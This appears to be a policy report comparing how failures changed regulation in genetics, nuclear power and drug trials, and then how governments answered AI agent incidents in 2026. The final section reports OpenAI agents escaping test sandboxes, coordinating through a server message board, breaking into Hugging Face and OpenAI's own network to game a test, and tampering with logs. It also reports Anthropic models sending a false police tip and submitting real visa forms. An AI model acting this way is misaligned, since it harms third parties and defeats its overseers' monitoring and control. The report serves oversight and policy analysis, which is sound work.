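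The following month the NIH took a more graduated approach in a draft that would replace the 1976 Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as altered organisms, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to the summary of changes by NIH (2026), one member of a local committee could approve some routine work, but institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website. The draft would tighten some rules and loosen others according to risk, as the Asilomar organisers had intended.

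### What made some controls last

These arrangements differed in their legal basis, and in who could end them:

| Arrangement | Basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA containment rules | Condition of NIH funding | Much looser by 1982; the NIH proposed a replacement in 2026 |
| Local biosafety committees | Condition of NIH funding | Still at work; the 2026 draft would give them more responsibility |
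| Local rules in and around Cambridge | Local law | Still common in 2024 |
| RAC review of gene therapy trials | Condition of NIH funding | Limited in 2016, ended in 2019 |
| FDA permission for gene therapy trials | Federal law | Still required |
| Limits on pathogen research | White House and agency policy | Replaced in 2017, 2024 and 2026 |

Controls based in law lasted longest, though that is not always an advantage. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and one proposal would have stopped all such research until somebody had assessed the risks. Neither house voted on any of them. If a bill with detailed containment rules had passed, the NIH might have needed another act of Congress to exempt K-12. The pathogen policies, by contrast, are too easy to change, because each administration can replace its predecessor's rules. They also cannot cover privately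 funded work as a whole without new law. A temporary law can also last if legislators keep renewing it, as Congress has done since 2015 with its ban on FDA review of trials with edited embryos.

A permanent body helps oversight last when it has other work to do. The FDA has staff, a budget and thousands of other products to regulate, so its authority over gene therapy did not depend on continued concern about gene therapy. It halted one class of trials in January 2003, eased the halt in April and kept the power to impose another. The RAC, by contrast, met at the NIH's discretion and had to find new work whenever its old work seemed finished. Local biosafety committees are modest bodies, but every institution that wants NIH money must have one. An industry can also fund its own permanent inspector, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

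How long oversight lasts also depends on who bears the burden, since the people who do the paperwork have a reason to keep asking for less of it. Scientists lobbied Congress against the bills in 1977. The exemption for K-12 followed a letter from representatives of the local committees, and a gene therapy adviser told Young that the 2019 change answered sponsors' complaints about duplicate oversight. Future trial participants cannot lobby in the same way because they do not yet know who they are. Paul Gelsinger spoke up for them only because he had already lost his son. Pathogen research is unusual because it could harm anyone. After Covid-19, many people who did not work in laboratories wanted stricter rules, and the burden fell on a fairly small group of researchers.

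Continued evidence of harm can outweigh those complaints, but only if people can see it. No recombinant DNA accident renewed the fears of 1974. In pathogen research, a near miss or an unexplained outbreak could revive the argument at any time.

### Learning or lost attention?

People who want to loosen a rule often point to years without an accident. How much that proves depends on how bad an accident could be. Suppose each laboratory has the same small chance $p$ of a serious escape in any year, and that laboratories have worked for a combined $n$ years without one. The probability of such a clean record is

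$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a laboratory has a chance $p$ of an escape each year, the chance of no escapes in $n$ laboratory-years falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So even after a clean record, $p$ could plausibly be as high as $3/n$. After 3,000 laboratory-years without an escape, the rate could still be one per 1,000 laboratory-years, or about one escape every ten years across 100 laboratories.

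This would be tolerable for weakened bacteria that cannot spread in the population, but for an influenza virus that researchers have made more contagious, it could mean a pandemic. A clean record therefore justified relaxing the rules more for K-12 than it could for H5N1, and biologists also had independent reasons to think K-12 harmless. Regulators of the most dangerous experiments cannot wait for enough accident-free years, so they need evidence about how an escape could happen and how far it would spread.

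Other evidence would also help distinguish learning from lost attention. If officials were learning, they should be able to name findings that changed their estimate of the risk, and different findings would have led them to keep the rule. They should also loosen the rule first where those findings apply, as the NIH did when it relaxed the rules for E. coli K-12 before those for other hosts. Lost attention is more likely when compliance slips before anyone has decided to change the rule, when overseers' budgets or meetings are cut without new safety data, or when the change follows a drop in news coverage. By these standards, the relaxations of 1979 to 1982 look mostly like learning, even though scientists were also pressing for them.

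The clearest case of lost attention came before Gelsinger's death. Gene therapists largely ignored their duty to report serious adverse events to the NIH, although the rule had not changed and nobody had shown that the reports were unnecessary.

The end of the RAC's reviews falls between these cases. Years of trials supported the claim that familiar vectors had become more predictable, but accident rates could not show that the public no longer needed to discuss the ethics of new ones. Finding out whether participants are worse off would require comparable records of harm from before and after 2019, and the NIH stopped updating its own database when it made the change.

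## Why some failures change the rules and others do not

The three genetics cases all led to new rules, though some of them later lapsed. Many other failures lead to no new rules. Political scientists have two main explanations for the difference. Thomas Birkland looks at how an event draws attention and strengthens groups that already want change. John Kingdon asks whether a workable proposal and willing politicians are available when the event draws attention.

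### Attention and organised groups

In Birkland's theory, a focusing event harms a particular place or group of people. Officials have time to play down a problem they learn of early, but not one revealed by a sudden public disaster.

A disaster exposes a failure of existing policy but does not change the rules by itself. Birkland argues that the exposed failure gives advocates of particular reforms more effective arguments. Congress had been deadlocked for years over oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska in 1989. DeLeo and colleagues recount in *During Disaster* that the spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped policy on other technologies.

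But attention can strengthen both sides of an argument. School shootings in the United States get enormous coverage but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive subjects, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. Birkland's theory therefore predicts new rules when an event helps one organised group much more than its opponents, and little change when no organised group cares about the problem or the opposing groups are equally strong.

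It would count against the theory if rules changed just as often after disasters without organised advocates as after disasters with them. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which differ in who campaigns about them.

DeLeo and colleagues tested the part of the theory about attention. They used counts of human cases of Covid-19, SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu from 1995 to 2020 to explain how often the *New York Times* and members of Congress mentioned these diseases. Covid-19 does not fit Birkland's definition, because it spread over months and experts had expected a pandemic, but it had a large effect on both. So an event does not have to be sudden to dominate the agenda, which suggests that the definition is too narrow for some kinds of crisis.

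### Three streams that have to meet

Kingdon based his theory on interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mostly on health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. He adapted an earlier model of how organisations make decisions. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately and combine unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains.

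He described three separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they must deal with, perhaps because of a disaster, a worrying statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, often for years. A proposal survives if it looks technically workable and affordable, and if specialists, the public and elected politicians can all accept it. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and what politicians take to be the national mood.

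Rules can change when the three streams meet. The streams can arrive in any order, and a proposal may be older than the problem it ends up solving. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait in and around government" for a suitable problem. He called people who connect proposals to problems policy entrepreneurs. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. They add that a disaster may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

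The attempt to control nuclear weapons after 1945 had two of the three streams. The atomic bomb had made the problem obvious, and American officials had a detailed proposal, the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. But the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), and rejected it. The Cold War soon ended any chance of compromise.

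Kingdon's theory predicts that even a terrible event will change little if there is no acceptable proposal or the politics are unfavourable. A major reform that officials invented from scratch after an event would be evidence against the theory. The recombinant DNA rules are close to an example, because Berg's committee called for a halt before anyone had a containment scheme, and the RAC then needed sixteen months to write one. A defender of Kingdon could reply that microbiologists had long used safety cabinets and restricted laboratories, so the parts of the solution already existed.

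That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit a case that seems to contradict it. A researcher who knows that the rules changed can nearly always find an earlier proposal that resembles them. In their guide to Kingdon's framework, DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of more than 300 studies, which found that researchers using it "do not all share the same definition of concepts". The streams may also not be fully separate. Cairney and Zahariadis note that policymakers may pay sustained attention to a problem only if they already know of a solution. A stricter test would be to record the available proposals and their supporters before an event, and then predict what would happen.

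The two theories often make the same prediction, because organised groups are usually the ones with proposals. They differ when a group has many supporters but no practical proposal. Such a group has a fair chance of changing the rules after a disaster under Birkland's theory, but very little chance under Kingdon's.

### A test on 85 countries

Most evidence for either theory comes from a few well-known cases. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for a general pattern after floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards.

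Their measure of policy came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations programme for reducing disaster risk. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The activities fell into five areas, such as early warning and preparedness. For each country $c$, the researchers took its average score $S$ in each area $p$ in two periods and averaged the changes:

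$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{p=1}^{5}\left(S_{c,p}^{\,2011\text{–}15} - S_{c,p}^{\,2007\text{–}11}\right)$$

They then measured what each country had suffered between 2007 and 2011, in number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is routine in one country may be a shock in another. A value of 2 means twice the usual harm. They repeated the analysis with averages going back 10, 20, 30 and 40 years to check that the result did not depend on the choice of average.

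Most of the 85 countries in the sample reported progress: 63 had higher scores, 17 had lower scores and 6 had no change (the published counts add up to 86). But countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, and differences in income, starting score and type of hazard did not explain this. Chile and Japan are both rich countries. Chile had economic losses of 5.47 times its long-term average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise in the study. Japan had losses of 3.40 times its average, and its score did not change.

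This is good evidence against the simple idea that bigger disasters bring more reform. It is much weaker evidence against Kingdon's theory, because the study did not measure which proposals were ready or whether the politics were favourable. An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose disasters raise the score by 0.3 in 20 countries that have plans ready, and lower it by 0.1 in 60 countries where rebuilding uses up the money for prevention. The average effect is zero, even though disasters changed the score in every country.

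Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that governments may have misjudged their own progress. A disaster could distort the scores further by showing officials that they had overrated their preparations. An honest government might then lower its score even as its policies improved. The scores also miss important changes. Japan's stayed the same after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, although the country shut down all its nuclear reactors and replaced its nuclear regulator. The study followed countries only until 2015, so it would have missed a reform as slow as China's regulation on new biomedical technologies, which took more than six years to go from draft to final version.

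### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Comparing accidents in one industry keeps the technology, and many of the institutions, roughly constant.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change how it handled operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls.

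At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the mistake could be dangerous at full power, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The near miss gave the industry nearly all the technical information it needed, but the industry changed almost nothing in response.

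In December 1979 American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and paid for it themselves. Its inspectors visit plants, compare their performance and spread lessons from one to another. The comparisons put pressure on the managers of weak plants, because managers at other companies can see the results.

Orders for nuclear plants in the United States collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but never more than four a year from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and building costs were rising. AI Impacts notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants and that safety regulation was already getting stricter. The accident could still have made the decline deeper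 or longer, since more cancellations followed in the early 1980s and the new requirements added to costs. But, as with the nuclear polls, a simple before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate its effect.

Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty. The harm stayed in one state, and American regulators could correct the faults the Kemeny commission had found without anyone else's agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, reassessed its voluntary safety standards, and in 1982 it began sending review teams to plants whose governments asked for them. In 1984 and 1985 it published voluntary guidelines on helping other countries after a nuclear accident and on warning them about radiation that might cross a border.

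On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark plant had detected the radiation two days after the explosion. The initial Soviet silence exposed an obvious gap, because no treaty generally required a country to tell others about such a release. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, countries began signing two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

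Kingdon's theory explains the speed well. The IAEA's guidelines gave the negotiators a starting text, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, so there was already a forum that both sides in the Cold War accepted. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was promoting a policy of greater openness. The conventions also placed few demands on countries, which had to report accidents and arrange help but were not told how to build or run a reactor. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Operators around the world set up their own association after Chernobyl, with inspections modelled on INPO's.

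The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents. An earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power, so its operators could not cool the reactors, and explosions followed. That September the members of the IAEA adopted a non-binding action plan on nuclear safety. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require countries to improve safety at older plants. In 2015 the convention's members adopted a declaration with no legal force instead.

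Part of the explanation is that most of the serious harm stayed in Japan, and that countries had already filled the simplest gap in international rules after Chernobyl. A rule on upgrading old reactors would also have cost countries with many of them a great deal of money, so they had good reason to resist it.

National responses to Fukushima were much stronger. Japan closed all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany decided to close all of its own, although the accident had done it no direct harm. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, which is consistent with Birkland's theory. The decision was also easier because Germany already had a plan to return to. It had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closing dates only months before the accident.

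### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers interested in AI policy have suggested that a disaster is most likely to produce an international agreement under five conditions: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. They drew these conditions from cases including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and Covid-19. The three genetics cases were not among them, so they offer a partly independent check on the conditions.

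| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | At home only | At home only | US reforms and INPO; no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly; costly | Non-binding plan; closures in Japan and Germany |
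| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mainly national | No harm had occurred | Feared only | Mostly, among scientists | Partly | NIH guidelines; no treaty |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | At home only | Yes, for his death | No | Partly | Yes; existing duties | Stricter US enforcement; no treaty |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Divided at home; only advisory abroad | Yes | No physical harm | In China, but not worldwide | A ban without penalties | New crimes in China and later Japan; no treaty |

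Chernobyl was the only case that met all five conditions and the only one that led to any treaty. That fits the proposal, but one success cannot show which conditions mattered. Chernobyl combined cross-border harm, aligned politics and a ready solution, so the treaties might have depended on all three or just one.

Judgments about politics are the least reliable part of the table because they are easily inferred from the outcome. For example, someone might conclude that governments' interests were aligned in 1986 because they signed the conventions, and not aligned after Fukushima because they refused to amend one. A condition judged this way cannot predict the outcome. Prediction would require evidence from before the negotiations, such as governments' stated positions or the burden the proposed rule would place on each of them.

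Covid-19 fits the proposal less well. Governments still dispute where the virus came from, and relations between the United States and China were bad, so at least two conditions were missing. Even so, members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in May 2025. They had negotiated for more than three years, the United States did not take part, and the text left important questions about sharing pathogens for later. The missing conditions seem to have slowed and weakened the agreement without preventing it. Alternatively, the scale of the harm may have made up for them.

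The table also shows that these conditions have little to do with national rules. Governments or regulators acted at home in all six cases, although in five of them no serious harm crossed a border. Their response depended more on the tools they already had. The FDA and the NIH could enforce existing duties within months of Gelsinger's death. Chinese legislators could attach prison terms to a ban that ministries had written fifteen years earlier. In 1974, American biologists had neither a regulator nor a set of rules for the work, and their first response was to stop it.

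### A quick technical fix: TGN1412

Some failures change the rules quickly, without a scandal about misconduct or a fight in a legislature. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy volunteers became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by activating certain immune cells. Two others received a placebo. Staff gave the injections about ten minutes apart. Within hours, all six who received the drug were seriously ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and their organs were beginning to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

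Unlike the Pennsylvania researchers, the team had largely followed its approved protocol. The dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, was 500 times lower than a dose that had not harmed monkeys. But the equivalent human cells reacted much more strongly than the monkeys' cells, so the usual safety margin was misleading.

A different calculation would have raised the alarm. The share of its targets that an antibody occupies depends roughly on its concentration $C$ and on $K$, the concentration at which half the targets are occupied:

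$$\text{share occupied} = \frac{C}{C+K}$$

For TGN1412, $K$ was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. A 70-kilogram man received 7 milligrams, which gives about 19 nanomoles per litre in his blood plasma. The share of targets occupied is then 19/(19 + 1.9), or about 91%. So the first dose, though meant to be cautious, was enough to produce close to the largest effect the drug could have. Occupying only 10% of the targets would have required a dose about 90 times lower.

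An expert group appointed by the British government reported by the end of 2006. The European Medicines Agency's new guidance on first trials in humans took effect in September 2007, less than eighteen months after the accident. It advised companies to consider the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, as well as the highest dose that had not harmed animals, and to leave enough time between dosing the first participants to see how each one reacted.

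Kingdon's theory easily explains this case. Everyone agreed on the problem, the remedy was cheap, and drug companies had little reason to fight a rule that might help them avoid the same disaster. European regulators already had to authorise such trials, so they could apply the guidance without a new law. The organised groups that Birkland describes played little part, since specialists settled most of the details.

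Gelsinger's death raised some of the same scientific questions about dose, but the response took much longer because a regulator cannot make researchers obey existing limits by rewriting a guideline.

The European guidance did not end such accidents. In January 2016 one volunteer died and others fell seriously ill in an early trial of a different kind of drug in Rennes, France. The agency revised its guidance the following year, adding detail on trials that raise the dose in stages and on when to stop.

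### The failures that are missing from the list

AI Impacts lists twelve events from nuclear power, medicine and other fields, and credits ten of them with changing policy. That proportion cannot show how often serious failures change the rules, because AI Impacts set out to collect events that had shaped policy.

Suppose an industry has 100 serious failures and 10 of them lead to new rules. Later writers discuss 8 of those 10, because the rules make them interesting, and only 2 of the other 90. Someone who reads all the histories will find 10 failures, 8 of which changed the rules, so the rate will appear to be 80% when it is actually 10%. This is selection bias, because whether a failure changed the rules affected whether anyone wrote about it.

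Lists like this can also include outcomes that an event did not cause. AI Impacts includes the Vienna Convention of 1985, an international treaty on protecting the ozone layer, among the results of the discovery of the ozone hole. But governments adopted the convention in March of that year, and British scientists did not publish the discovery until May. The discovery may well have helped to bring about the stronger Montreal Protocol of 1987. AI Impacts also attributes the same European restrictions on genetically modified crops to both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither involved modified crops.

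Whether a failure appears to have changed the rules also depends on when one checks, because a new government can take it up later. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that suspicions about a laboratory origin for Covid-19 had brought no significant policy changes. The White House then tightened its rules on pathogen research in 2024 and again in 2026.

Severe accidents can be missing from AI Impacts' list because a government hid them. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away. The explosion ranks just below Chernobyl and Fukushima on the international scale for nuclear accidents. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge it for about three decades, and AI Impacts does not list it.

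Selection bias also makes it hard to learn why rules change. A researcher who studied only Chernobyl might wrongly conclude that an institution like the IAEA is enough to produce a treaty. The IAEA also existed at the time of Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and neither accident led to one.

The remedy is to choose the cases before looking at the results, as Nohrstedt and colleagues did when they took their disasters from an international database. For gene therapy, a researcher could list every death since 1990 that doctors attributed to a treatment and record what regulators did in the five years after each one. Such a list would probably have omitted the girl who died in Shanghai until journalists reported her death.

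## AI incidents up to 2026 and how governments responded

### Two accidents with self-driving cars

Two road accidents tested how American regulators would react when an AI system hurt someone. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who should have braked was watching a television programme on a phone.

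Uber stopped testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. It resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and handed its self-driving unit to a competitor two years later. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the employee eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Little changed for the rest of the industry. Before the end of 2018, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service in the suburbs around Tempe. Congress never passed the bill on self-driving cars that it was considering. The federal road safety agency did order companies to report crashes in 2021, though it was also reacting to crashes of ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems.

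On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, and suspended the company's permits three weeks after the accident. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

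Cruise's incomplete reports probably hurt the company more than the collision, which a human driver had started. They also gave the authorities a specific violation to punish. The road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from reports required by the 2021 order, and the company paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

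An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can act as well as answer questions, for example by running programs or using websites. Developers test how well their agents can hack to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) explains how the company's sandboxes failed. OpenAI let its agents fetch software packages from an internal server that could reach the internet. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others began to leave and answer messages, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May an agent had found a way to make the server forward its requests to the internet.

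In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. The company resumed its hacking tests. Agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding.

In the test they were taking, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no known solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. Over the next two days, agents combined the passwords with several previously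 unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

Most of the agents took no part in compromising Hugging Face. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board, and about 700 of those helped with the compromise (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Some agents read the board and declined to join in, and a few took steps to stop others from transferring private data.

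The attack was useless even as a way to cheat on the test. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct answer from code published online. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent used the intended method, but the agents had read that the test did, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a convincing solution.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of such events into three kinds: how developers trained and designed the agent, the circumstances and inputs it met, and errors in its own observation, reasoning or action. The breach had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI's training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The tests gave agents no safe way to give up on an impossible task, and the message board exposed each agent to the others' goals. One agent paused because it doubted it had permission to attack Hugging Face.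 Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Rebuilding the server removed one route to the internet but left the other causes in place, which helps explain why the repair failed so quickly.

### The harm, and how it became known

The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, along with passwords to its databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The breach was both an intrusion and a near miss, because agents with that much access could have done far more damage.

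Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public. It called the incident "unprecedented" and admitted that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

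OpenAI could have known much sooner. One of its teams had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the server crash in July did not understand what that meant. Similarly, after the near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in 1977, a written warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

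### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review had found three Anthropic models had compromised the systems of three organisations. The NIH had made a similar discovery after Jesse Gelsinger's death, when it asked other researchers for their safety data. In 2026, however, Anthropic searched its own records and decided what to publish, without a request from any government agency.

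The cause at Anthropic differed from the cause at OpenAI. An outside company, Irregular, ran the tests with Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between them left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were instructed to attack a target in what they were told was a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much wider search that found four cases in total, all from tests Irregular had built. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

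On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents, which mostly involved ordinary tasks on live websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

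Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had also worked around websites' restrictions during internal use, outside any test.

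Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second, shorter part of that delay.

Other companies were slower to disclose incidents once they knew about them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal for Medicare statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

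### The responses in order

The responses up to early December 2026 ranged from internal company decisions to threatened fines:

| Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its newest models; Anthropic pauses some training and security tests | Voluntary |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports on the Hugging Face breach | Voluntary; OpenAI set the scope |
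| September | California officials say the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting | Binding law that did not apply |
| September | AI companies sign an accord with the White House | Voluntary; President Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI in California | Undecided; an injunction would bind OpenAI |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Liability rules only proposed |
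| 9 October | Anthropic turns off live internet access for its internal tests | Voluntary |
| 9 October | A White House task force demands that companies disclose incidents at once | Presented as compulsory; no stated penalty |
| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information | Based on binding law, but lawyers dispute whether it applies |
| 15 October | The task force adopts a charter and gives itself 120 days | No new rules |
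| 16 October | Three US agencies publish guidance on incidents | Voluntary |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission may open formal investigations | Reported plan; could end in fines |
| Start of 2027 | Reporting laws take effect in New York and Illinois | Binding, with a narrow definition of an incident |

### Company pauses and an outside inquiry

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it planned to release, and locked away the research model mainly responsible for the breach. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in such tests. Responders to its most severe alerts are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", a term people in AI policy use for an event short of global catastrophe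 that makes a larger future risk credible.

Anthropic's pause was shorter and narrower, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It covered some training, outside partners' security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, Anthropic's own tests of those models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

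No law required these pauses, which cost the companies money and delayed their work. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. In 1974, by contrast, Berg's committee asked a whole field to wait and called an international meeting to decide what came next.

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warning signs in May, the server crash on 4 July and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. Redwood Research says the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its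 claims was not part of their task. OpenAI therefore remains the only source for some of the most important questions, including why nobody acted on what one team saw in May.

### Reporting laws that did not fit

California already had a law on AI incidents, SB 53. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

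The law's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Painter told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. This arguably came close to meeting the deception clause, but the officials evidently thought it fell short. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027 but keep essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known escapes has clearly met it.

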